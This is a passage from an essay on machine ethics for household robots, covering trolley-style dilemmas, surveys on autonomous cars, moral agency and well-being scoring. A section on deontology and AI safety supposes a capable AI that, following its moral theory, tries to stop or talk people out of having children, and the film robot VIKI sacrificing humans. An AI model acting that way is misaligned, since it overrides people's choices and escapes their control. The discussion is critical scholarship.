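In the film that Grau discusses, a central computer called VIKI faces a large-scale version of the problem. It decides that Asimov's first law protects humanity as a whole, and that "some humans must be sacrificed" to save the species from itself. Grau observes that the film gives no reason to think VIKI has calculated wrongly, yet the audience is clearly meant to want the detective, Del Spooner, to stop it.

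Spooner hates robots because one rescued him instead of the drowning girl. His chance of survival was 45% and hers was 11%, so expected utility favors trying to save her only if

0.11 × value of saving the girl > 0.45 × value of saving Spooner

Dividing 0.45 by 0.11 gives about 4.1, so a utilitarian robot would save her only if saving her were worth more than about 4.1 times as much as saving Spooner. A robot that values the two lives equally will save Spooner.

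Grau considers whether the robot should have valued the girl's rescue more than Spooner's, rather than equally, because she has more years ahead of her, is probably capable of more joy than the grumpy Spooner, and may have more people who would grieve for her. He compares the rescue to a poker hand, where a long shot is worth playing if the pot is big enough.

The other benefits of saving the girl would have to be very large to outweigh Spooner's better chance of survival. Suppose he can expect 40 more years and she can expect 70. Trying to save him is worth 0.45 × 40 = 18 expected years, and trying to save her is worth 0.11 × 70 = 7.7. If each of her years were 1.5 times as good as one of his, her total would rise to about 11.6. For trying to save her to be the better choice, sparing her family grief and all the other benefits of her survival would have to be worth about 59 more of his years.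 A better chance of survival would make more difference. At 26%, her extra years alone would be enough.

Grau doubts that Spooner is bothered by a miscalculation. As evidence that Spooner objects to calculating at all, Grau cites a later scene in which another robot is about to help Spooner defeat VIKI, and Spooner orders it to save a woman he cares about instead. If the first robot had used better figures, found that saving the girl was slightly better, and saved her for that reason, it would have satisfied someone who thought it had miscalculated, but not someone who thought that a child's life doesn't belong in a calculation.

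Spooner says that "11% is more than enough", which sounds like a rule somewhere in between, where a child comes first as long as there's a real chance of saving her. A robot could follow that rule without comparing the value of two lives, but it would still have to estimate the chance.

The rescue is also a poor example of what Rawls was worried about. The robot can't reach both people, and it doesn't use the girl to save Spooner or take anything from her. A robot that refused to compare totals might toss a coin to give each person an equal chance of being the one it tries to save. Spooner's chance of survival would then be 22.5% and the girl's 5.5%, so the robot would save 0.28 lives on average, compared with 0.45 if it always tried to save Spooner.

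### The owner and the stranger

A household robot is more likely to face a conflict between its owner and someone else. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) ask whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to help a stranger if this delays its work for its owner, and whether the owner should be able to choose that setting. They leave both questions open, using them to show how hard it is to define "good" behavior for such a robot.

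Suppose a robot is looking after Nora when a man collapses across the street. If leaving her only means that her tea gets cold, the robot should go to him. But suppose Nora came home from the hospital that morning, and leaving her would raise her risk of dying by 3 percentage points while lowering his by 10. (These numbers are invented.) An impartial utilitarian robot would still go to him, even though Nora bought it to watch over her at times like this.

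An owner's setting could be a weight on Nora's well-being, as in Gips's formula. The robot would stay if it weighted her well-being more than about 3.3 times as heavily as the stranger's, because 3.3 × 3 is about 10. If she set the weight to 100, the robot would stay even if leaving raised her risk by just over one in a thousand.

The weight would also affect whether the robot harms strangers. With Nora's weight at 4, a robot that only adds up weighted risks would steal a neighbor's medicine if this cut Nora's risk by 3 points and raised the neighbor's by 10. Most people think a nurse may put her own patient first but may not rob another patient to help her own. A single weight can't represent that distinction, so the setting would need a separate rule against harming other people.

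A utilitarian can justify staying with Nora without counting her well-being for more than the stranger's. The robot knows her medical history and not his, and it can call an ambulance for him from her bedside. If people couldn't count on their robots to stay, they might not buy them, and then the robots would help nobody. This last reason depends on what customers want, which researchers have studied for self-driving cars.

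### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys, each of 182 to 451 US residents. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

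People were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 participants imagined riding in the car, some of them with a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy it on a scale from 1 to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. Participants who imagined the car sacrificing them and their relative gave a median of 19 to one that minimized casualties. In the fourth survey, 267 participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people, but 33 as a car for themselves.

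Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want others to have utilitarian cars but want their own car to protect them. A government could require all cars to minimize casualties, but average support for a law enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it.

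They conclude that the regulation might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose that self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and that making them sacrifice their passengers would prevent another 20. A single day's delay would lead to 27 deaths, more than the regulation would prevent in a year. A utilitarian government might therefore allow cars that protect their passengers, just as a utilitarian manufacturer might sell Nora a robot that stays with her.

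These surveys are less relevant to the surgeon case, because the man with the healthy organs hasn't accepted any risk, unlike a person who knowingly buys a utilitarian car. But participants in the fourth survey also rated highly a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people, even though that pedestrian hadn't agreed to anything either. People seem more willing to accept a sacrifice on the road than in a hospital.

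Later work partly supports these findings. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of research on cars that fit in with other road users, describes a 2023 online study by Joo and Kim in which participants rated utilitarian algorithms as more ethical and more beneficial to society. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports less support for cars that sacrifice the person inside. Participants preferred saving two pedestrians over one whether a human or an AI decided, but they preferred saving two pedestrians over the driver only when a human decided. They may therefore be more tolerant of an AI that protects its driver. The first surveys mostly asked about saving ten people, which may explain some of the difference.

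What people say they would buy can also differ from what they actually buy. In *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), the car researchers describe these surveys as a kind of science fiction, because respondents had to imagine a technology that wasn't yet available to them. Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2024, but people still couldn't buy a fully autonomous car. Taxi passengers decide whether to take a ride and can't compare moral algorithms, so the purchase ratings may be a poor guide to how people behave.

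### The runaway mine train

Psychologists have also asked whether people hold robots to a different standard from humans. In 2015 Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 people, using a dilemma set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash, killing them all. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner.

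The second experiment gave a striking result, which Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, summarize. It shows the share of participants who thought each decision morally wrong:

| Decision | Repairman | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the train | 49% | 13% |
| Leave it alone | 15% | 30% |

People seemed to want the robot to act like a utilitarian and the man not to intervene. But this difference between man and robot disappeared when Scheutz and Malle changed the story so that hitting the single miner slows the train. The miner's death is then a means of saving the others, as in the surgeon's case, rather than a side effect. Among 199 participants, 36% thought it wrong to switch the train and 16% thought it wrong not to. The new version also put more emphasis on saving lives, so it isn't certain which change mattered.

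The same participants then judged the other agent, and the order affected their answers. Of those who judged the repairman first, 14% thought he was wrong to leave the train alone, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did the same. If the order of two questions can more than double the disapproval, the percentages are an unreliable basis for a robot's moral rules.

The results for blame have held up better. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report three more studies in which people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, and the reverse for humans. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared Japan with the United States. In their second experiment, the agent could stop the train by opening a chute, which would drop one worker to his death. They analyzed answers from 712 students in Japan and 422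 people in the United States.

| Average blame | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the chute | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Leaves it shut | 14.3 | 23.7 |

Robots got more blame than humans for leaving the chute shut, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the American sample alone. But people blamed the robot much more for killing one person than for letting four die. Based on these figures, a company that wanted to avoid blame would build a robot that does nothing in this situation. The averages exclude the 19% of Japanese and 25% of American participants in the robot groups who rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment, for example because it was "just a robot".

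*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports another series of three experiments, which compared the trolley dilemma, in which someone diverts a trolley toward one person to save several, with the footbridge dilemma. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants in the third experiment blamed an AI more than a human for diverting the trolley. That conflicts with the mine studies, where participants mostly blamed robots about as much as humans for acting, or blamed them less.

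Written dilemmas like these also leave out much of what makes a real decision hard. Participants are told that four people will certainly die unless someone acts, whereas a real robot would have only estimates from its sensors. Participants risk nothing by answering and don't have to live with the robot afterward. A majority's approval can't show that the sacrifice is right. Even if 70% of people would switch the train, doing so may still violate the rights of the miner on the side rail.

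Who programmed the robot matters, but the stories usually leave it out. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave each of 1,002 US adults one of four versions of the mine dilemma.

| Who the participants judged | Switching is permissible | Should switch |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
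| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

In the last case, the questions were about programming the robot to switch the train. People judged the robot about as they judged the man, but approval was lower when the story mentioned the engineers. Some of the differences are too small to be sure of, especially those between the repairman and the last two groups. Across all four groups, 89 people said that switching was impermissible but should happen anyway. Perhaps they thought it was both the best available choice and a wrong to the man on the side rail.

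Chen and Xie suggest two reasons for the drop. People may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all, which would fit the nine studies of driving, legal, medical and military decisions in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Or they may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy. A repairman has seconds to decide about one train, while engineers can spend months on a decision that applies to every train their robots encounter. The Utilibot's engineers would be in the same position, since they would set its scores before it entered anyone's home.

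## Whether moral constraints apply to a machine

A repairman who diverts the runaway mine train may violate a moral constraint, a limit on what people may do to someone even when crossing it would produce more good overall. It is less clear whether a robot can violate one. A moral agent is a being that can have duties and be responsible for what it does. A rock isn't a moral agent, so it does nothing wrong if it falls and kills a miner. In a chapter of *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017), the philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argued that robots aren't moral agents either, and that this affects how robots should behave.

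### Robots that can do no wrong

Moral constraints limit what moral agents may do. If robots aren't moral agents, these constraints don't bind them, and people should judge robots' actions by their results. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves conclude that an ethics for robots ought to be consequentialist. But people are moral agents, so it may still be wrong for them to build consequentialist robots.

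If a robot diverted the mine train because of a random glitch, people could be glad, just as they would rather a falling rock hit one miner than four. But an engineer who programs the robot to divert the train has made a decision that will kill someone, and she can't blame the robot for it any more than a bomber can blame the timer. If a constraint forbids the repairman to divert the train, it presumably forbids her to have a robot do it. So it could be better if robots did certain things that nobody is permitted to build them to do.

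Later writers have supported the claim that today's machines aren't moral agents. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, point out that these machines have no well-being, have no special obligations to anyone, aren't responsible for their behavior and can't respond to moral duties. According to Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, existing AI systems can't act intentionally because they have no mental states. Semler separates agents whose actions can be wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them, and argues that current systems are neither. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because they work within the rigid limits of objectives that people gave them.

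A future machine might qualify, and Semler thinks it could without being conscious. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, had already argued that engineers will face serious difficulties whether or not machines become conscious. A machine without consciousness may lack capacities that people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. A conscious machine may have moral standing, which would make it questionable to create one to do our bidding.

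The move from "constraints don't bind robots" to "robots should produce the best results" is harder to defend. A machine that can't have duties can't have a duty to maximize well-being either. Francis and Karhu think it is misleading at best to talk about what such machines "ought" to do. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that a toaster ought to toast bread, in the sense that it is defective if it doesn't. In that sense, a military robot ought to fire whenever an authorized person orders it to, even at an innocent civilian. Engineers can't use this kind of "ought" to decide what to build.

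People can make a machine behave as if moral constraints applied to it. A lawnmower has no moral duties, but manufacturers still fit it with a guard. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly argues that people can require AI to conform to human norms while keeping the moral and legal responsibility themselves. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a method for agents that plan with a Markov decision process, as the Utilibot would. The method looks for the policy that does the job best among those that satisfy a set of ethical or social norms. A robot could, for example, discard every plan that involves stealing from a neighbor and then pick the best of the rest.

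### A small chance of doing wrong

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves thought that uncertainty could sometimes make it permissible to build a robot that ignores moral constraints. According to Francis and Karhu, the argument relies on a difference between harms and benefits. The reason to provide a benefit weakens in proportion to the chance of providing it, but the constraint against causing harm might weaken faster as the chance of harm falls. It might be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, yet permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches. An engineer could then program a robot to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, if there was only a 0.01% chance that the robot would ever face that choice.

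For example, let p be the chance that the choice arises, and suppose, using invented formulas, that the benefit is worth 100p and the constraint has a strength of 1,000p². If the choice is certain to arise, p is 1 and the constraint outweighs the benefit by 1,000 to 100. If p is 0.0001, the benefit is worth 0.01 and the constraint has a strength of only 0.00001, so the engineer may go ahead. The benefit outweighs the constraint whenever p is below 10%.

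Francis and Karhu would find it surprising if reasons against harming differed from reasons to benefit in this way. The suggestion also conflicts with independence, a standard axiom of decision theory. Under this axiom, someone who thinks it worse to kill to spare people the headaches than not to should also think it worse to take a 0.01% chance of doing so, other things being equal. Even people who think that no number of headaches outweighs a death can keep the axiom, because Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach have worked out a decision theory for such views that satisfies it.

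The number of robots matters too. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves expected self-driving cars to face conflicts between rights and utility very rarely. That may be true of a single car, but Francis and Karhu consider a company that expects to sell 100,000, each with a 0.01% chance of facing such a conflict. The probability that none of them ever does is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045%. The same formula gives the results for smaller fleets:

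| Robots sold | Chance that at least one faces a conflict | Average number that do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.9955% | 10 |

The company can be practically certain that its software will kill someone, so the constraint regains nearly its full strength. Now suppose the company lets its customers choose, and all 100,000 buyers select the setting that ignores constraints. Each buyer creates a risk of only 0.01%, which Talbot, Jenkins and Purves might allow, but about ten people still die. It would be odd if the company could make its policy permissible just by letting customers choose the setting.

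### Programming a machine to do what a person may not do

Although Francis and Karhu doubt this argument, they agree that people may sometimes program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a person to do. They argue against what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, the view that it is permissible to program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human being could permissibly do it there. The thesis would simplify engineers' work, because to decide what a robot should do about the mine train, they would only have to decide what the repairman should do.

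Francis and Karhu think this misunderstands programming. An engineer who programs a car to brake for pedestrians gives it a disposition to brake, which it may act on many times or never. A disposition can also change what other people do if they know about it. Francis and Karhu imagine a police department that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots and announces that the robots will respond to any kidnapping with immediate lethal force, which will kill the hostages too. If would-be kidnappers believe this, they may give up kidnapping. It could then be permissible to program the robots this way, although it would be wrong for a person to order such an attack during an actual kidnapping.

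The deterrent would have to prevent almost all kidnappings. Suppose there are 100 kidnappings a year, each with one hostage, and negotiators save 95 of the hostages. The robots would save more lives than the negotiators only if their reputation cut kidnappings to fewer than five a year. Francis and Karhu make the same argument about a device that would destroy the world after a nuclear attack, but they assume that rival states are certain to behave rationally and that nothing can go wrong.

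They add that it can also be wrong to program a machine to do something a person is permitted to do. If a burglar threatens Nora with a knife, a visiting friend may give him the code to her safe. But if burglars knew that her model of robot always gave up the code, they would have a reason to threaten everyone who owned one.

Another difference is that programmers often don't know who will gain and who will lose. In Francis and Karhu's main example, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle are unconscious and have blood types A, B and AB. They have a disease that will soon reach an A, B or AB stage, each equally likely and the same for all three patients. Whichever stage occurs will be harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and fatal to the other two. A medical robot can give a drug to all three or to none. The drug saves the two who would have died and kills the one who would have lived.

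| Stage (each has a 1/3 chance) | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle die | Ali dies |
| B | Ali and Annabelle die | Bianca dies |
| AB | Ali and Bianca die | Annabelle dies |

Each patient dies in two of the three stages without the drug and in one with it, so the drug lowers everyone's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3.

If a doctor already knows that the disease has reached the A stage, giving the drug means knowingly killing Ali, who would otherwise live, to save two other people. Most people would be reluctant to do that. An engineer who has to program the robot before the disease develops doesn't know whom the drug will kill. Francis and Karhu think she may program the robot to give it, since that improves every patient's chances. The robot will then give the drug even if the disease reaches the A stage, when a doctor who knew the stage would not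 be permitted to give it.

But the engineer knows that the drug will kill one person to save two, whatever the stage. If she would judge it wrong at the A stage, the B stage and the AB stage, it seems she should judge it wrong now. Philosophers call this the Principle of Full Information. Francis and Karhu reply that it fits badly with other common beliefs. Most people think that preventing one death matters more than preventing millions of headaches. The trucks that deliver aspirin for minor pains are bound to kill a few people in traffic, so by this principle the deliveries should stop, which hardly anyone believes.

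A utilitarian would say that the aspirin case shows instead that enough headaches do outweigh a death. The philosopher Alastair Norcross has used a similar example to argue for this. Utilitarians also find nothing puzzling about the medical robot, because they think the doctor, like the robot, should give the drug.

Francis and Karhu also give a more direct argument that doesn't depend on headaches. Suppose the drug comes in three versions, each of which affects only one patient. Giving Ali his version halves his risk of death. This is like operating on an unconscious man who has a 2/3 chance of dying of cancer without surgery and a 1/3 chance of dying in surgery. It would be absurd to leave him with the higher risk just to make sure that no surgeon kills him. The same reasoning applies to Bianca and Annabelle, and giving all three their own versions has the same results as giving everyone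 the original drug. The argument is persuasive because treating one patient doesn't make another worse off.

### Frick's test

The medical robot fails the Decomposition Test, which the philosopher Johann Frick proposed in 2015. Under this test, a procedure with several stages is permissible only if the actions at every stage are justifiable to each person at that time. Frick applies it to stages carried out by a programmed machine as well as those carried out by people. By the time the robot gives the drug at the A stage, Ali has nothing to gain from it, and nobody could justify that action to him.

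Frick supports the test with a case about 100 children who have paraplegia. A doctor could start a machine that automatically picks ten of them in a fair lottery, performs lethal experiments on them and uses the results to cure the other 90. Even if a 90% chance of a cure is worth a 10% chance of death to each child, Frick thinks it would be wrong to start the machine. Yet he would allow the doctor to give all 100 children a risky pill that would kill ten and cure the rest. For Frick, the difference is that the machine kills ten particular children after the lottery has picked them, when nobody could justify the experiments to them.

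Francis and Karhu reply that a machine's behavior is not something people can justify or fail to justify. People can ask whether the doctor was right to start the process, but after that there is no human action left to assess. Francis and Karhu also change the example so that the doctor presses a button that kills ten children at random, and researchers then study the bodies. None of the children objected to this use of their bodies. Every stage now passes Frick's test, because pressing the button is in each child's interest at the time and nobody has a complaint about the research. But if the automatic experiments were wrong, pressing the button seems wrong too, so the test doesn't explain why. Francis and Karhu suggest that killing children in order to experiment on their bodies is especially wrong.

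Frick could restate his test so that it doesn't require machines to justify anything. In the new version, a nurse, who is a moral agent, stands beside the medical robot's off switch. If she knows that the disease has reached the A stage and leaves the robot on, she lets it kill Ali. If she ought to switch it off, there was no point in programming it to give the drug.

Francis and Karhu recognize this problem. One of their answers is to limit their conclusion to machines that nobody will be able to stop or reprogram. They also suggest that a fair procedure might give the nurse a reason to let the machine run. In their example, ten people could receive 10 units of well-being each, or a lottery could give eight of them 12 units and the other two 5, raising the average to 10.6. Once the organizers have held the lottery, they should arguably stick to the result, even if they would otherwise have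 divided everything equally. Sticking to the result seems reasonable for units of well-being, but it's harder to accept when the nurse could still save the person who lost.

If improving everyone's chances were always enough to justify a policy, that standard would justify too much. Killing healthy people for their organs might improve everyone's chances under certain conditions, and so might ambulances built not to brake for a pedestrian when stopping would cost more lives on board. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* rejects a theory that compares the strength of people's claims by what they can expect before anyone knows how things will turn out. Its reason is that many nonconsequentialists would find the theory's implications very hard to accept. Francis and Karhu say only that a policy gets some justification from being in everyone's interest beforehand, so they can still condemn the ambulances.

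Semler argues that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong, however reliable and accurate they are, because it replaces moral actions with mere behavior. This objection would apply to the medical robot, but Francis and Karhu could answer that the engineer acts for moral reasons when she writes the program. That is a good answer for the medical robot, which faces one choice that she has thought through, but it is less convincing for a household planner that combines thousands of scores into decisions nobody foresaw.

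### Whether constraints would make a robot safer

A utilitarian robot will do dangerous things whenever they maximize expected utility, so engineers might want to install moral constraints for safety, whether or not such constraints apply to machines. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that a robot that follows constraints wouldn't necessarily be safer.

An absolute ban is hard to apply under uncertainty. A robot that refused all risk would never mop, so engineers would have to set a threshold. But a threshold by itself gives the robot no way to choose between two options that both exceed it. For example, Nora's robot might be forbidden to take any option with more than a 0.5% chance of injuring her when her kitchen curtain catches fire. If the robot throws water on it, there is a 5% chance that she will slip. If it doesn't, there is a 40% chance that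 she will get burned. The robot should throw the water, but its rule forbids both options. A threshold for each action also doesn't limit the total risk from repeating it. If the robot takes a 0.5% risk of a fall every time it mops, there is a 63% chance of at least one fall in 200 moppings.

An engineer could add a rule that the robot should choose the least harmful option when every option breaks the limit. It would then resemble Bauer's robot, which calculates only when its rules don't settle the matter. This would resolve the curtain case, but the robot would still need estimates of how likely and how bad each injury is, which are most of what the Utilibot needs. D'Alessandro notes that philosophers have proposed ways to fit prohibitions into decisions about risk, but none has won wide acceptance.

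D'Alessandro is more concerned about very capable AI systems that follow a moral theory wherever it leads. Many theories with constraints hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons to benefit them. Everyone who is born will suffer some harm, and the benefits of an ordinary life may not exceed the harms by enough to justify creating that life. A machine could therefore conclude that having children is wrong. If it expected people to use it to help create enormous numbers of new people, it might try to stop them. In a related argument, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill start from common beliefs about harm and conclude that people should do as little as possible, because almost any action slightly changes who will be born and so helps cause whatever those people suffer.

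D'Alessandro thinks Charlotte Unruh gives the best response to this argument. Unruh holds that when an action doesn't raise anyone's risk beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. This fits well with what Francis and Karhu say about giving Ali his own drug, since the drug lowers his risk.

The exact wording of a constraint matters. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", which may not violate constraints even to prevent similar or greater violations by others. A machine that followed it couldn't violate people's rights to stop them from having children. But D'Alessandro points out that some philosophers think an agent should commit a smaller wrong now to avoid committing larger ones later, and a machine might reason the same way about what people will make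 it do. The machine could also talk people out of having children, perhaps with superhuman skill, without breaking any rules.

Refusing to add up losses across people has its own dangers. Some philosophers who refuse would decide whom to save by tossing a coin weighted by the number of people on each side. If a machine used this method to choose between human extinction and the death of half the population, there would be a one-in-three chance that it would let everyone die.

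When morality and safety conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, D'Alessandro would put safety first, partly because extinction is irreversible. People also can't be certain that a machine is following the correct morality. The rules have to be right, the training has to have installed them, the machine has to apply them correctly, and it has to approximate them well where it can't apply them directly. If each of these four conditions had a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 66%.

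Only a machine far more powerful than a floor-mopping robot could cause these disasters. They show that constraints alone are not a complete safety plan, but engineers can give a household robot a short list of prohibitions without committing themselves to a whole moral theory. For example, they can forbid it to steal medicine without also asking it to work out whether Nora's granddaughter should have a baby.

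### When the robot knows who lives there

The arguments about who is responsible apply to household robots with little change. The makers of Nora's robot can do wrong even if the robot itself can't. Nora might reasonably assume that her robot will never have to choose between two people's lives, but a company with 100,000 customers can't assume that about all of its customers' robots.

Francis and Karhu's argument from ignorance applies to a household robot only while it is at the factory. The engineers don't know whether Ruth or Sam will be the one with asthma. If each future resident is equally likely to be on either side of such conflicts, a rule that minimizes total harm gives everyone the best prospects. But once the robot is in the flat, Sam's asthma and Ruth's poor sleep are known. If they choose its settings then, Ruth already knows that she will be the one woken. She might still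 agree to the rule for Sam's sake, but it no longer improves her own prospects.

Household robots also have off switches, and manufacturers can update their software. Francis and Karhu's conclusion about the medical robot is best supported for machines that nobody can stop or reprogram, so it is weaker for most robots that people would want at home.

The neighbors may never have had an equal chance of benefiting. Suppose that in an emergency, a robot is allowed to raise a neighbor's risk of death by 1 percentage point if doing so lowers its owner's by 3. If everyone owned such a robot, everyone could expect to gain. But a neighbor who can't afford one bears the extra risk and gets nothing in return, so the engineers can't tell him that the rule is in his interest, even before they know who he is.

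The argument for giving Ali his own drug also applies in Nora's home, because it didn't require the patient's identity to be unknown. Utilibot 1.0 would give its owner an aspirin for a suspected heart attack, although aspirin is risky in some strokes. Suppose Nora has a 10% chance of dying without the aspirin and an 8% chance with it, including a 1% chance that the aspirin kills her. A robot forbidden to ever risk causing a death would withhold it. But both the risk and the benefit are Nora's, and nobody else loses anything, so her engineers may program the robot to offer it. Unlike Ali, Nora may be awake, in which case the robot can ask her first.

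## Whether the robot's measure captures a person's well-being

A robot deciding whether to offer Nora an aspirin has to compare the chance of saving her with the chance of harming her, so it needs a score for how good or bad each outcome would be. Cloos based the Utilibot's scores on vital signs. He thought this avoided arbitrary values because healthy vital signs are the same for the whole species. But to maximize well-being, the robot needs scores that reflect how well someone's life is going, and vital signs are a doubtful guide to that.

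### A fever almost as bad as death

On Cloos's scale, death scores −1000, optimal vital signs score +1000 and a fever of 104°F might score −800. The order is sensible, since health is better than a fever, which is better than death. If the robot only had to rank outcomes that were certain to happen, the order would be enough, and a fever could score +900 without changing the robot's choices.

But the robot multiplies its scores by probabilities, so the gaps between them determine which risks it takes. Decision theorists give such numbers a meaning by asking about gambles. Suppose a patient can either keep the fever or take a gamble with a probability p of death and a probability 1 − p of perfect health. If the two options are equally good, then:

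U(fever) = p × (−1000) + (1 − p) × 1000 = 1000 − 2000p

If U(fever) is −800, p is 0.9, so the robot rates having the fever for certain as equal to a gamble with a 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of perfect health. A drug that killed 85% of patients and cured the rest at once would score −700, so the robot would choose it over the fever.

| Score for the fever | Risk of death that the robot would accept to avoid it |
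|---|---|
| −800 | 90% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +900 | 5% |
| +999.9 | 0.005% |

All four scores for the fever fall between those for death and health. Most people with a fever that will pass in a few days would accept only a tiny risk of death to get rid of it, so the last row is the most realistic.

Cloos suggested scoring outcomes by their distance from the best or most extreme values, but applying this method to body temperature doesn't give a fever of 104°F a score of −800 either. On a straight line from 98.6°F (+1000) to 108°F (−1000), that fever scores about −150, which still makes it as bad as a 57% chance of death. If it scores −800, each degree of fever up to 104°F lowers the score by about 333 points and each degree above it by only 50, although the higher temperatures are the ones that kill.

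The scale looks better if the robot scores each day separately. Three days at −800 instead of +1000 is a loss of 5,400 points, the same as losing 2.7 days of healthy life. For someone with 40 healthy years ahead, that is equivalent to a risk of death of about 1 in 5,400. But the problem remains for lasting conditions. If someone's vital signs scored −800 for the rest of their life, the robot would accept a 90% risk of death for a cure, even if the person felt well.

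Many people with high blood pressure feel well. It is bad mainly because it can lead to strokes and heart disease, and the User Network already includes the risk of a stroke. If the robot also gives the reading itself a low score, it counts part of the harm twice. A widower with a blood pressure of 120/80 would get an excellent score even if he were lonely.

Engineers could get better numbers by asking people which risks they would take. This would fit Cloos's summary of decision theory, in which utilities represent preferences between outcomes. But people's answers would differ. A retired singer might risk more to save her voice than Nora would. The scores would then depend on what each person cares about, so Cloos could no longer defend them by pointing to the biology of the species.

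### Pleasure, pain and memory

Utilibot 2.0 would measure pleasure and pain as experienced utility. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished this from decision utility, the value that people's choices reveal. To measure experienced utility, researchers ask people how good or bad they feel from moment to moment and add up the ratings over time, so an hour at +3 counts as much as half an hour at +6.

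This is an improvement, because the widower's loneliness now lowers his score and a good cup of tea raises it. But people don't remember experiences by adding up moments. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

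A robot that changed the dressing on Nora's leg could face the same conflict. Suppose the quick way takes three minutes at −8 per minute, for a total of −24. The gentle way then adds two minutes at −3, for a total of −30. If Nora's memory mostly reflects the worst moment and the last one, she'll remember the gentle way as less painful and ask for it next time. A robot that maximizes experienced utility would refuse. A hedonist could say that Nora's memory misleads her, but she will live with that memory for much longer than five minutes, and it may affect whether she lets anyone change the dressing again.

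To maximize the sum of Nora's momentary well-being, Utilibot 2.0 would also need her to rate her moments, but few people would want to rate every minute of the day. The only questionnaire Cloos mentions for version 2.0 is the 36-question health survey. Its mood questions ask how people felt over the past four weeks, so the robot would be relying on Nora's memory of how she felt.

Happiness, which version 3.0 was meant to approximate, may also differ from a surplus of pleasure over pain. New parents can have a lot of bad nights and still be happy with their lives. If version 3.0 looked after two people, it would also have to compare one person's happiness with the other's.

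### Comparing two people's scores

Asking about gambles can show how much worse Sam finds one outcome than another, but it doesn't fix the size of his units. If U describes his preferences correctly, so does

U′ = a × U + b

for any positive number a and any number b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both describe the weather correctly. Doubling all of Sam's scores wouldn't change any choice he makes for himself. It could change what a robot does for him and Ruth together.

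Suppose Ruth wants the bedroom window open and Sam wants it closed.

| Open the window | Ruth | Sam | Total | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's original units | +4 | −3 | +1 | Opens it |
| Sam's scores doubled | +4 | −6 | −2 | Leaves it closed |

Nothing in Sam's choices about his own risks shows which row is correct.

One solution is to give everyone the same top and bottom scores. Cloos's scale would do this if the robot used it for two people, since either person's death would score −1000 and either person's perfect health +1000. This seems fair, but the scores are set equal by choice, without measuring what each person feels. If Sam's joys and miseries are twice as intense as Ruth's, the shared scale won't show it. The scale also counts a death at 90 as equal to a death at 9, unless the robot adds up the years lost.

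The problem is less serious when one loss is much larger than the other. People agree that Sam's asthma attack is worse than Ruth's mild annoyance, and a robot could learn many such comparisons from them. But when the losses are close, the result depends on the units the engineers picked. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, leans toward satisfying idealized preferences, but leaves open how to compare the strength of different agents' preferences and which entities count as agents.

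### How much "maximize well-being" leaves open

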